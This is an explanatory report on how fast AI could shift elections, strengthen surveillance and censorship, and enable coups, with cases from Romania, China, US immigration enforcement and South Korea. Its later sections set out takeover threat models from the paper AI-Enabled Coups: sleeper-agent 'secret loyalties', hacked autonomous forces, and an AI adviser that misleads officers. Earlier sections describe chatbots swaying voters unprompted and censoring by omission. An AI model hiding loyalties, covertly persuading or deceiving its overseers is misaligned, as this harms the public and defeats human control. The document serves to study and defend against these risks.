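|---|---|---|
| Voters | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
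| Within reach | 5,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Talk to the chatbot | 44,000 | 2,100,000 |
| Change their vote | 4,400 | 210,000 |
| Still changed after a month | 1,500 | 70,000 |
| Left after rivals respond | 740 | 35,000 |

The campaign gains 740 votes, which would decide only an extremely close election. The company gains 35,000. If all of these votes come from the opposing candidate, the margin moves by 70,000 votes, or 0.7 percentage points. Poland's 2025 presidential election, one of the three that Lin and colleagues studied, had a margin of 1.8 points.

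The company's figure is probably too high. Many people who search with a chatbot never ask about politics, most countries have several popular assistants, and at the American rate of 1 in 25 the gain falls to 14,000 votes. A subtle hint in an answer may also persuade less than open argument. But the table counts only one conversation per person, and people use assistants every week. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations keep the effect alive or add to it.

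A campaign chatbot's reach matters much more than its persuasive skill. Doubling its persuasiveness would raise the campaign's gain from 740 votes to about 1,500, but if it talked to as many people as the assistant does, the gain would be 47 times as large. Persuasive skill is also getting easier to obtain. In the 2025 study, extra training made a small, publicly downloadable model as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, so a campaign's rivals could have a persuasive chatbot too.

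### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues first compared chatbots with human persuasion in surveys, where people had to pay attention. A chatbot did about as well as a video of a teacher, and in a second experiment about as well as real campaign ads. These results are less impressive than those of the debate contest, perhaps because Chen's chatbots were older and were told to build rapport instead of presenting many facts.

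They estimated that persuading a voter outside a survey would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot, depending on how people were recruited, compared with $100 with online video ads.

The comparison depends on an assumption that favors the chatbot. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of an ad's survey effect would carry over to real life. They used the lowest answer, 1%, for the ads but assumed that all of the chatbot's survey effect would carry over. At 1%, an ad moves 0.05% of viewers, which costs $100 per vote at 5 cents per view. The median expert's answer was 14%, which would lower the cost to about $7 and make ads far cheaper than chatbots.

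Scale is the other difficulty. Chen and colleagues calculate that if half of American adults saw the Meta ad, it would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes in a country of more than 150 million voters. They concluded in 2025 that chatbots did not yet threaten democracy much more than existing campaign methods, but that this could change as more people used chatbots.

In the 2026 US midterms, some campaigns used AI agents to hold text conversations with voters, whose phone numbers campaigns often already have. One was the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia who described himself as "personally pretty against AI." The agents can hold thousands of conversations a day, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Volunteers can manage far fewer, but many voters ignore campaign texts whether a person or an AI writes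 them.

### Slovakia and Romania

The best-known cases of AI in elections so far involve fakes and social media rather than conversation. Two days before Slovakia voted in September 2023, a fake recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Slovak rules restrict election coverage just before polling day, which made the recording harder to rebut. His party lost by about five points, but there is no good evidence that it decided the result.

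Romania's case had far larger consequences. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who campaigned mainly on TikTok, won the first round of the presidential election on November 24, 2024, with about 23% of the vote. Most polls had put him in single digits. On December 4 the president released intelligence reports describing paid influencers and a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active two weeks before the vote. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on December 6, two days before the runoff. Its reasons included the hidden use of digital technology and AI in the campaign.

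The released reports contain much more about coordinated accounts and payments than about AI, so Romania is weak evidence for AI persuasion but better evidence about timing. The accounts needed only weeks, and the response came 12 days after the first round. That left a usable delay of two days, but only because Romania's system has a second round. If the first round had been final, the court would have had to remove a president-elect.

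Critics of the annulment, including US Vice President JD Vance, accused the judges of overturning a vote on flimsy evidence. Georgescu could not stand again, and another nationalist, George Simion, won the first round of the new election in May 2025 before losing the runoff. Persuasion is legal, so a court can stop it only by finding that somebody broke another rule, such as one on campaign funding.

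### An audience already in place

ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, by OpenAI's count, and has probably passed a billion since. A company with such a widely used assistant doesn't have to buy ads or collect phone numbers to reach people, because they come to it with their own questions. NPR reports that Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. ChatGPT told him that it shouldn't try to manipulate his views or tell him how to vote.

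Companies can change such behavior quickly. Assistants follow written instructions that their makers can edit in minutes, and retraining a model takes weeks or months and requires no new factory. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado gave 24 models 11 tests of political orientation, and most scored left of center. He also found that a modest amount of extra training could move a model to a chosen place on the political spectrum.

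An AI assistant may sway people even if nobody tells it to. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Yujin Potter and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with Claude 3, Llama 3 and GPT-4 over five exchanges. The researchers didn't instruct the models to support either candidate. Joe Biden, then the Democratic candidate, led Trump by 0.7 points among the participants before the conversations and by 4.6 points afterwards. These models are at least two generations behind today's, and companies say they have worked on the problem since. OpenAI, for example, says it monitors its models for political bias.

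Outsiders can influence the answers too. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that campaigns now write web pages for chatbots to find and repeat. This gives a company's rivals some influence over what its assistant tells voters, although the company still decides which sources the assistant relies on.

NPR also asked five assistants to recommend candidates in New York. All five refused at first. When the reporters said they were in a hurry, Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI produced lists of candidates, while Gemini still refused. The lists matched the political views the reporters had described, so they are evidence of weak safeguards rather than of a slant towards one party.

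Wrong information about how to vote could matter more than argument, because its effect doesn't fade. A voter who misses the registration deadline can't vote, whatever she believes. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI products in October 2026 and found that 5.9% of answers on voting procedures contained errors that could mislead a voter. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to a third of those questions. Anthropic replied that the test had partly used a version for developers, which may lack some safeguards, but the nonprofit said that the ordinary version did about as badly. These errors were apparently accidental, but a company that wanted to keep one party's supporters at home could produce them on purpose. That would be a crime, and the company's own records might prove it.

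Outsiders notice crude changes to an AI assistant's answers sooner than subtle ones. In May 2025 xAI's assistant, Grok, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Users noticed within hours, and xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions. A slight bias in answers about one Senate race would be much harder to find, since each user sees only a few answers. Auditors would have to ask thousands of questions and know what a neutral answer looks like. A state that controlled the assistant could also censor the auditors' findings.

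The nonprofit collected its data in October, and NPR published the results on November 2. Americans voted the next day.

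## How fast can AI strengthen surveillance and censorship?

AI can strengthen surveillance and censorship quickly where there is an installed base, meaning equipment, networks and audiences already in place that new software can use at once. A company with millions of chatbot users can change what they read by editing a few instructions. Similarly, a government that already watches its citizens through cameras, phones, online platforms and official databases can add better software within months, and sometimes within weeks, although those systems took decades to build. A state with paper records and few cameras would have to build the hardware first.

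### From a camera to an arrest

Better software speeds up some steps between a camera and an arrest much more than others.

| Step | What AI can do | What the step still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Little, since cameras, phones and forms already do this | Equipment, and a law or habit of keeping the data |
| Identifying people | Match a face or number plate to a name in seconds | A photo or record to compare |
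| Linking records | Combine police, health, travel and tax files | Agencies that share data, willingly or under orders |
| Choosing whom to pursue | Rank people by supposed risk, or map their addresses | Someone to set the criteria and, in many countries, legal grounds for an arrest |
| Making the arrest | Send officers to the right place | Officers who will go |

Censoring a post takes few steps. Software scans the post as the user uploads it and estimates how likely it is to break the rules. It then blocks the post, shows it to fewer people or passes it to a human reviewer. The platform owns everything it needs for this, and the process requires no fieldwork.

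### Years of cameras, weeks of software

China launched Skynet, a national video surveillance project, in 2011. By 2017 a *People's Daily* magazine claimed 20 million cameras, and outside estimates now run to hundreds of millions, according to *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the think tank the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. During the 2010s police added face recognition, phone trackers and biometric databases. In 2020 the police ministry's newspaper reported that Hangzhou's "City Brain", which combines the city's data, had recognized a fugitive on the street and that officers had arrested him within 17 minutes.

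The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 language model in January 2025. In February, Hangzhou announced that City Brain was using R1 to help process data, and many local police forces made similar announcements that year. Shanghai's case-handling system, which joins the records of police, prosecutors and courts, took about two years to build, from 2017 to 2019. The city's prosecutors added DeepSeek's software to their own case-handling model in March 2025. If that model recommends prosecution, a prosecutor who wants to drop the case must send a superior an explanation, which leaves a record of leniency that might once have gone unnoticed.

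Most of these accounts come from officials and vendors, who have reason to exaggerate, as Ryan and colleagues point out. The accounts show how quickly a police force can install a model, but not whether the model helps catch anyone sooner.

### Did face recognition reduce protest?

The best measurement of results comes from an older paper, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). It compared 9,267 reported episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with police purchases of face-recognition AI in each prefecture, the administrative level below the province. In the quarter after unrest, police bought more of this software and more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of recruits worked at desks.

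Finding out whether the software worked was harder, because police buy it where unrest is already common. The economists therefore used the weather, which police can't choose. Some weather makes protest more likely, especially when people elsewhere in the country are already protesting. They asked whether such weather led to less unrest where police had more AI, using roughly this equation:

U = β₁A + β₂W + β₃(W × A)

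U is unrest, W is how strongly the weather favors it, and A is the stock of face-recognition contracts the police had signed by the previous quarter. All three are measured in standard deviations from the average, and the full equation allows for differences between prefectures and between quarters. The main estimates are 0.92 for β₂ and −0.23 for β₃, so a one-unit rise in W changes unrest by 0.92 − 0.23A. Unrest therefore rises by 0.92 with an average stock of contracts and by 0.69, a quarter less, with a stock one standard deviation above average. The reduction was half or more where police had also bought many cameras. Cameras without AI made no difference.

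This is fairly good evidence that the software helped, though police forces didn't receive it at random. AI bought by public bodies such as schools and hospitals had no such effect, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects well-run prefectures having both more AI and less unrest. The unrest data come from news reports, and only about a quarter of the episodes were protests; the rest were demands or threats. The economists do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. They measured the AI that police had accumulated over several years, so their results are weak evidence of how soon a sudden software update would reduce protest.

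The newer evidence is mixed. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns, some holding up blank sheets of paper. Surveillance cameras did not prevent the protests, but police later traced protesters and warned them at home, including some who had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer. The government dropped most Covid restrictions within about two weeks, although the virus was also spreading too fast to contain.

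### Censoring posts and answers

Chinese law makes platforms responsible for what their users post. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, three of the largest technology companies, built AI systems to screen posts and now sell them to smaller firms. Ryan and colleagues found that these systems can delete banned material within seconds. But they also reviewed about 100 job advertisements from 2025 and found that companies were still hiring human censors with "political acumen", most often for $420 to $840 a month. These censors handle satire, coded speech and posts in languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan. Their decisions also train the software, so companies will probably need fewer of them.

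Censoring chatbots requires a different method because there is no post to delete. Under a national standard, Chinese developers are expected to test each model on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and to reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or "undesirable".

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in six languages for *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*. They found both hard censorship, where a model refuses to answer, and soft censorship, where it omits or plays down important facts. Models from all three groups censored, mostly in ways tailored to the provider's home audience. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, a 2025 audit of DeepSeek-R1, found few refusals but many omissions, which are harder for users to notice, and more of the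 vocabulary of state newspapers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1's censorship persists across languages and in smaller models trained on its output.

Some of the censorship happens outside the model. In the Australian study's test with 200 sensitive images, the Chinese models Qwen and GLM gave no answer more often when they ran on their makers' own servers than on outside companies' servers. A company can change such a filter without retraining the model. None of these studies measured whether censored answers change what people believe or do, though the persuasion experiments suggest that a model's choice of facts matters.

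### American immigration enforcement

In the United States, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, has added software to older systems about as quickly. In mid-April 2025 it gave Palantir, a longtime contractor, $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, with a prototype due by September 25, according to Axios' *Palantir's partnership with ICE deepens* (2025). ICE added the work to an existing contract. CorpWatch's *Palantir Documents Expose How Trump Administration Tracks Migrants for Deportation* reports that ICE argued no other vendor had the infrastructure to deliver a prototype in under six months. On September 25 ICE awarded a follow-on contract, and the notice described ImmigrationOS as already in use, according to ExecutiveGov's *Palantir Lands ICE Contract for ImmigrationOS Support*.

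| System | Timing | Data it uses | Documented or intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImmigrationOS | Contract in April 2025, in use by September | Immigration case records, including visa overstays and departures | Choosing whom to remove, tracking people who leave, planning deportations |
| Mobile Fortify | Launched around June 2025 | Travelers' face photos, Border Patrol records, fingerprints and immigration histories | Identifying people on the street from a phone |
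| ELITE | In use by late 2025 | Addresses from the federal health department and other sources | Mapping possible targets and choosing areas to search |

Mobile Fortify shows most clearly how existing systems can speed up deployment. The government had spent years on pilots, rules and privacy reviews for face recognition at the border. The phone app lets agents on city streets search the same records used at the border. When Illinois and Chicago sued in January 2026, they said agents had already used the app more than 100,000 times. They also said the government could keep the data for up to 15 years, even for citizens, according to Biometric Update's *ICE's expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy*.

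ICE says that ImmigrationOS helps it prioritize violent criminals, gang members and people who overstay visas, and track who has left. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, says in its privacy analysis that agents use the Mobile Fortify app to check whether someone is a citizen, since they don't know this when they first meet. It also denies that the app violates constitutional rights. Illinois and Chicago counter that Congress authorized the technology for people entering and leaving the country, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*. House Democrats introduced a bill in January to ban the app except for identification at ports of entry.

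The fullest account of ELITE comes from a lawsuit in Oregon. An officer testified that the app was "kind of like Google Maps" and plotted people with an "immigration nexus", which could include anyone who had ever dealt with the immigration authorities, even if they had since become citizens. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* also reports testimony that ELITE's leads were, generally speaking, "not accurate". In Woodburn, officers followed a van because its registered owner was on a target list, without checking who was driving.

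In February 2026 a judge ordered agents in Oregon to stop making arrests without a warrant unless the person was likely to escape. The order didn't ban the software. The government appealed on April 6, according to Yoder's (2026) case summary, *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*.

The original purpose of a database doesn't reliably limit its use. Court filings in Maine, unsealed in the autumn of 2026, allege that agents photographed people observing ICE operations and stored the pictures in a Palantir-hosted case database. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists the allegation alongside the ImmigrationOS contract. Kimery (2026) explains in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* that ICE's records on a person can also reach border officers.

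Getting data from an unwilling owner takes longer. New York City did not hand over records about residents of a Bronx homeless shelter until the federal government went to court, where a judge ordered the city in November 2026 to comply with the subpoena (Scripps News' *Judge orders Mamdani to comply with ICE records request in NYC* (2026)). Federal agencies can get data from each other faster, as the Department of Government Efficiency did in 2025.

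ICE's face-recognition app, Mobile Fortify, worked from the day it launched, about seven months before Illinois sued, so the lawsuit came too late to delay its initial use. By June 2026, ICE wanted to give its face-recognition technology to thousands of local police officers, according to Techdirt's critical commentary *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026).

### False matches and bad news

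Face recognition makes many mistakes when it searches for a few people among many. Suppose a city scans a million faces a day, 100 of them belonging to wanted people. The software recognizes 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other people, or about 100. More than half of the alerts are then false, even though the software correctly clears 99.99% of the people who aren't wanted. False matches are more common in street use. *Πώς η ICE συλλαμβάνει κόσμο με αναγνώριση προσώπου στο κινητό*, from the Greek site Dnews, quotes Nathan Freed Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union, who argues that ICE uses its app in exactly the conditions that produce the most false matches, such as poor light and people turning away.

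Mistakes restrain a government only if somebody makes it face consequences for them. In Xinjiang, the region where China has detained Uyghurs on a vast scale, a police system wrongly marked some people as high risk, and officers had orders to follow it anyway. The people it flagged suffered for its errors. But even a government that doesn't care about those people wastes police time on the wrong suspects and may miss its real opponents.

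Rulers also depend on officials who prefer to report success. A police chief who has bought an expensive system has little reason to tell his superiors that it doesn't work. Heavy censorship worsens the problem by removing complaints that might have warned the ruler about a bad local government. A central government could have AI read raw posts and camera footage instead of waiting for officials' reports, but frightened people write fewer honest posts.

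Citizens also adapt. Chinese internet users invent new code words faster than software learns to recognize them, which is one reason companies still employ censors. Covering their faces didn't protect the protesters of 2022, probably because police could also track their phones. In the United States, protesters film masked agents, and people donate dashboard cameras to record them.

### Who carries out the orders

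Even if AI could identify every protester, police would still need time to act on the information. Suppose software identifies 10,000 protesters overnight and the police want to warn each one at home. If a visit takes two officers two hours, including travel, 500 officers working eight-hour days need ten days. A million protesters would take them 1,000 days. A government therefore gains most from surveillance while protests are small. This may help explain why Chinese censors pay so much attention to posts that could bring people together, a pattern that *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) traces to research from 2013.

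Software can impose some punishments without officers. Tencent's software scores users' behavior and penalizes repeat offenders more heavily, and a Shanghai town ordered a system that would detect illegal parking and enforce the rules automatically. A government could block a dissident's bank card or train tickets the same way if the bank and the railway already follow its instructions. Detention still requires guards, and officers sent to arrest their neighbors can refuse.

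## How much new hardware does a seizure of power need?

A group that enough officers obey can take over a government with the weapons, vehicles and radios those officers already have. The years it takes to field an aircraft or open a chip factory give no protection against such a group, which is the most serious objection to the argument from delay. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) cites a count of more than 200 successful coups by military officers and other members of the elite between 1950 and 2010, all carried out without AI.

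Coups are rare in mature democracies, although their armies have far more equipment than plotters would need. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think this is because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

### Why a few battalions can be enough

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh analyzed 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. He thinks a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what everyone else is doing. Earlier writers had compared coups to battles, which the stronger side wins, or to elections among officers, which the more popular side wins.

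Most officers don't want to fire on their own army or lose soldiers for a lost cause. They try to end up on the winning side, but must guess which side that is from very little information. Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won, often by seizing the radio station.

A simple rule, cruder than Singh's own model, captures an officer's choice. He goes along with the coup if

p > (F + C) / (F + S)

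where p is the chance he gives the coup of succeeding, F is what he loses by backing a coup that fails, S is what he loses by opposing one that succeeds, and C is what it costs him to break his oath, whoever wins. Suppose F is 20 years in prison, S is 10 years, and he doesn't care about his oath, so C is 0. He goes along once he thinks the coup has more than a two-in-three chance. A broadcast that raises his estimate from 50% to 80% changes his choice, even if he likes the plotters no better than before. But if breaking his oath would feel as bad as ten years in prison, the threshold rises to 100% and no broadcast can win him over.

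In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Davidson said that a tenth of the military might be enough to seize power even if most of the others support the government, as long as those supporters don't know how many they are. He and his co-authors write in their paper that coups have succeeded with "just a few battalions", usually several hundred soldiers each, that could keep other forces from intervening. The same uncertainty can also defeat a coup. In the Soviet Union in 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side spread the impression that soldiers were deserting the coup. The plotters then doubted that their troops would obey and called off the attack on parliament.

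Singh concludes that ideology matters little, which implies that C is small. The historian Danny Orbach disagrees in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017). The German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944 told their colleagues that the whole army was with them, but few believed it once they knew Hitler was alive. In Tokyo in 1936, rebel officers did well at first but lost all support when the emperor ordered the army to stop them. Orbach also notes that seven of the eight coups Singh studied most closely took place in Ghana. In one of those, in 1967, the plotters controlled the flow of information, but loyal mid-level officers still arrested them, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*.

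A single broadcast also convinces fewer people than it used to. During the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, rebels seized a major television station, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan addressed the country through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks. Singh's theory still explains well how a few battalions can win, but it works less well where soldiers strongly believe a coup is wrong.

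### Six hours in Seoul

On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops and police to the National Assembly and the election commission. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demand it, so the troops had to keep 151 lawmakers from meeting and voting to end it.

During South Korea's 2024 martial law crisis, police failed to keep lawmakers from voting. Some lawmakers climbed the walls of the National Assembly, and citizens pushed others through the police lines. About two and a half hours after martial law was announced, lawmakers voted 190 to 0 to end it. The cabinet lifted it at 4:30 a.m., six hours after it began, according to Wikipedia's *2024 South Korean martial law crisis*.

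When President Yoon declared martial law in South Korea, he had soldiers, helicopters, buses and armored vehicles, but his troops were not willing to use them fully. Elite troops avoided scuffles and walked when they could have run, according to The Asia Business Daily's *It Is President Yoon Who Must Face the Reality of Martial Law*. The Korea Times (2024) reported that soldiers sent to take the election commission's servers stalled by eating instant noodles at a convenience store. They took nothing from the commission, and a lawmaker credited their "passive resistance".

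The vote would not have been enough without this reluctance. In 1952 a South Korean president ignored a similar vote. I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience*, a commentary by constitutional lawyers, attributes the different outcome in 2024 to how citizens, soldiers, police and officials responded.

There are other explanations. A former senior officer of the Special Warfare Command said the troops had no clear plan or purpose, according to The Korea Daily's *Martial law forces of millennials and Gen Z resist unreasonable orders*. Egypt Independent published an account by two people who drove to the Assembly that night expecting blocked highways, and found the way clear. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience* gives much of the credit to citizens who blocked armored vehicles with their bodies. But people can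 stop a vehicle this way only if the driver is unwilling to run them over.

The case is less reassuring than it looks because the planning was bad, and an AI adviser could improve a plan without any new machines. But even a better plan would have needed soldiers to carry it out. Obedient soldiers were the scarcest resource that night, and no AI in 2024 could have made the reluctant ones obey. Replacing them would have required large numbers of machines that could do a soldier's job, and the army had none.

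The usable delay, B, was barely positive. Yoon had announced the decree on television, so nobody needed time to notice it, and the Assembly needed about two and a half hours to vote. The troops hadn't gained control of the chamber by then, partly because they didn't want to. If they had secured it within an hour, B would have been about minus one and a half hours.

### Five ways AI could supply the obedience

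*AI-Enabled Coups* considers AI that is far more capable than today's and can outperform top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. For an autonomous weapon, F and C are both zero unless its makers build in a reason to refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe four ways to seize power with such weapons and discuss how AI could help with older methods.

| Path | Who could use it | Must the military already have autonomous forces? | Where the delay falls |
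|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure: the machines obey one person | A head of state or senior officer | Yes | Buying and fielding the machines |
| Secret loyalties: the machines obey someone outside the chain of command | Most likely the head of an AI company | Yes | Buying and fielding the machines |
| Hacking the machines | A small group with far better hacking AI than anyone else | Yes | Buying and fielding the machines |
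| Rapid, secret build-out of a private force | A head of state, a senior officer or the head of a dominant company | No | Designing weapons, building factories and producing the force |
| AI help with an ordinary coup, or with backsliding, in which a leader removes checks on his power step by step | A head of state or a group of officers | No | Winning over or replacing people |

A president could gain control of a robot army through a flawed command structure, without any technical trick. He is often the formal head of the armed forces, so he can argue that military robots should obey him, as soldiers do. Soldiers also have a duty to refuse illegal orders, but today's military AI only follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for checking that those instructions are legal. In a war or an arms race, a government might deploy the robots before anyone has decided which orders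 they should refuse. Davidson told AXRP that a robot army loyal to the president would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but that he couldn't be confident the text forbids one.

Secret loyalties are harder to create. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a behavior until something triggers it, but secretly training a leading company's main model this way would currently be very difficult. It would become much easier if AI replaced most of the company's researchers, because an executive could then order the AI to make its successors loyal to him, and few people would be in a position to notice. Those successors might later design or run military systems. The loyalty could be introduced years before the military ordered anything, so inspecting the systems when the military buys them might be too late.

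Hackers can already get into military systems, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think too few of those systems are autonomous for anyone to stage a coup by hacking them. That could change if one company's AI designed most of an army's machines, because they might share flaws. Controlling a hacked system is the hard part of most cyber operations, as Maschmeyer's cases show, and a plotter would have to control many at once. Disabling the forces that might resist is easier, and it could be enough for a plotter with some forces of his own.

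Only the secret build-out would bypass the military's purchases. Davidson and his co-authors accept that raising a private army today is slow and conspicuous, because it takes many people a long time. They think AI could design weapons much faster, and robots could build them with no human workers to alert the authorities. Their example is a company that automates its own research, raises trillions of dollars, fills factories with general-purpose robots and then switches them to making drones. Most of those steps would be public, and the company would need an industrial base that would take time to build even on Binder's fastest estimates. A head of state could hide the work more easily inside a secret military program.

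Davidson is unsure whether a leader could stage a coup using only exclusive access to powerful AI, without machines already in the military. He said this was "a lot less clear" and depended on the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about superintelligence. He thinks such a leader would more likely use the AI for advice on getting loyal systems into the armed forces, and would then have to wait for those systems to be deployed.

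### AI help with the older methods

Leaders can also weaken democracy without a coup. Davidson's examples are Venezuela, which took decades to go from a fairly healthy democracy to authoritarian rule, and Hungary, whose government gradually removed checks on its power. Both governments depended on large numbers of supporters and officials. AI could reduce that dependence by doing officials' work, and a leader could use the extra capacity to enforce laws selectively against his opponents.

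A leader doesn't need armed robots to seize power, and office software spreads much faster than new weapons do. The delay comes from the courts and from the people the leader would have to persuade, dismiss or replace. It may be short, since the Department of Government Efficiency gained access to agency systems within weeks, though it still relied on existing staff for most of the agencies' work.

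AI strategy advice is a less certain threat. Davidson thinks models will learn political strategy later than programming and mathematics, because programmers can check code automatically, while a political plan may take years to succeed or fail and depends on many other people. Somebody would also have to act on the advice. The risk is more direct if most officers come to rely on the same AI adviser. Whoever controlled it could tell them all at once that a coup already had the army's support, which in Singh's terms would raise every officer's p. The armed forces would first have to adopt the adviser, but that could happen quickly.

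Plotters also need cooperation after they win. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed back power because so much of society was dissatisfied with how it ran the country. An economy with enough AI workers and robots could keep running through a general strike, but building such an economy would take years. Until then, plotters who took the capital quickly could still struggle to govern the country.

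### Protection that ends with deployment

Slow procurement therefore protects against the first three paths in the table, but that protection can end before the military is fully automated. Suppose autonomous units make up 0.5% of an army's strength and their share doubles every year. The whole army is autonomous after about 7.6 years, but the share reaches Davidson's figure of a tenth after about 4.3 years. His figure is an illustration that assumes the other forces stay passive, and it would be higher if human units actively resisted. Even so, the public will be protected for less time than it takes to automate the whole army.

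The buildup could take place over those 4.3 years without anyone planning a coup. Every purchase could be lawful, and Congress could approve each one in public. A president elected in year five would inherit the machines, and if they obeyed whoever held the office, he would only have to give an order. His conversion time would be hours, compared with more than four years for a plotter who had started in year zero. Courts and legislatures that take months to respond would have had time to act against the plotter but not against the president.

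Changing who commands the machines could take even less time than deploying a new weapon's software, because a government wouldn't have to replace the machines or retrain anyone. A hidden loyalty or a stolen password could have the same effect as a formal order.

The Pentagon's purchases of small drones suggest that some of the hardware may arrive before the AI does. But small drones can't occupy a building or guard prisoners. As of late 2026, no army has machines that can fully replace its soldiers, so the need for new hardware is a real protection against a seizure of power.

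### Safeguards at the point of purchase

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want the safeguards in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup. Procurement is a good time to introduce them, since the buyer can still change the design or refuse to pay. Their main proposals for military systems are:

- Buy from several suppliers, and make sure that they rely on AI from different developers. Otherwise one developer's hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect every supplier's machines.
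- Divide command, so that no single person controls enough machines for a coup. Different officers could each command a small group, or several officials could have to approve large operations, possibly with a court able to veto them.
- Train the systems to follow the law and refuse illegal orders, and have independent groups test them in a wide range of situations. More speculatively, ban autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens.
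- Audit the models, their training data and the code behind them for secret loyalties.
- Fit off-switches that people can operate remotely and that don't depend on the AI's own judgment.

The first two would have to be demanding. If a plotter needs a tenth of the force and no officer controls more than 2%, he has to recruit at least five officers, any of whom could report him. But if four suppliers each provide a quarter of the machines, a single compromised supplier controls more than twice what the plotter needs. Four suppliers are enough only if the other three quarters of the force would actively resist. Machines that stopped and waited during a constitutional crisis would help the plotter, because a small force wins if the rest of the machines stay out.

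An army would worry that an enemy could trigger the off-switch in wartime, and a plotter who got hold of it could turn off the forces defending the government. Several people in different institutions would probably have to share control, which would make the switch slower to use.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are very unsure which rules would work best, and they acknowledge that a powerful leader might remove many of them on the way to seizing power. They still think the rules would help, because many potential plotters may be opportunists who would act only if given an easy chance, and other powerful people would have reasons to resist changes that weakened them. They also argue that a government can't unilaterally change the terms of service on AI it buys.

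That last argument is weaker than it was. A government that can't change one supplier's terms can buy from another with looser terms, and President Trump has already told agencies to drop Anthropic. Under his June 2026 memorandum, a supplier also couldn't switch off its systems to stop an illegal order. Legislatures could write the safeguards into law, making them harder for a president to drop, but they would have to do so before the machines arrived.

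Even a machine that reliably followed the law would need to know what the law was. Yoon's decree came from the official with the power to declare martial law, and he denies the charges, according to CNA's *Seoul court upholds ex-president Yoon's election conviction*. The Constitutional Court removed him from office unanimously, as I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* describes, but not until April 2025, four months after the decree. The soldiers at the election commission had to decide that night whether to obey, and a machine that obeyed until a court ruled otherwise would have taken the servers.

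## Would rivals notice a build-up and act in time?

President Yoon announced martial law on television, but a government or company using AI to gain power would probably keep quiet about it. Its rivals would have a good chance of spotting new data centers and factories, which take months or years to build and are hard to hide. They would be much less likely to notice if it started using its existing chips differently.

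### What a build-up reveals

A group that wants more computing power has to deal with many outsiders, and any of them can give it away.

| What the group needs | What outsiders can find | How the group might hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Substations, power lines, requests for a grid connection | Generate power on site |
| Buildings and cooling | Cleared land, new roofs, rows of large fans | Build underground, or use many small sites |
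| Permits | Applications that list generators, buildings and owners | Build where officials keep permits secret |
| Chips | Suppliers' sales and shipping records | Smuggle them, or buy through front companies |
| Staff | Job advertisements, leaks, whistleblowers | Recruit quietly, or let AI do the work |

Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, publishes detailed estimates of data centers. Its *Methodology* describes how researchers learn of a site from news reports, company announcements or social media, then look for it in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana. A modern AI data center has cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators and a substation nearby, which distinguish it from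 a warehouse.

The cooling equipment also gives away the size of a site, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. The researchers estimate the power available to the computers, P, as

P = n × c / h

where n is the number of cooling units, c is the heat each unit can remove, and h allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, which came to 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit listed the water flow through the towers, which works out at about 212 megawatts.

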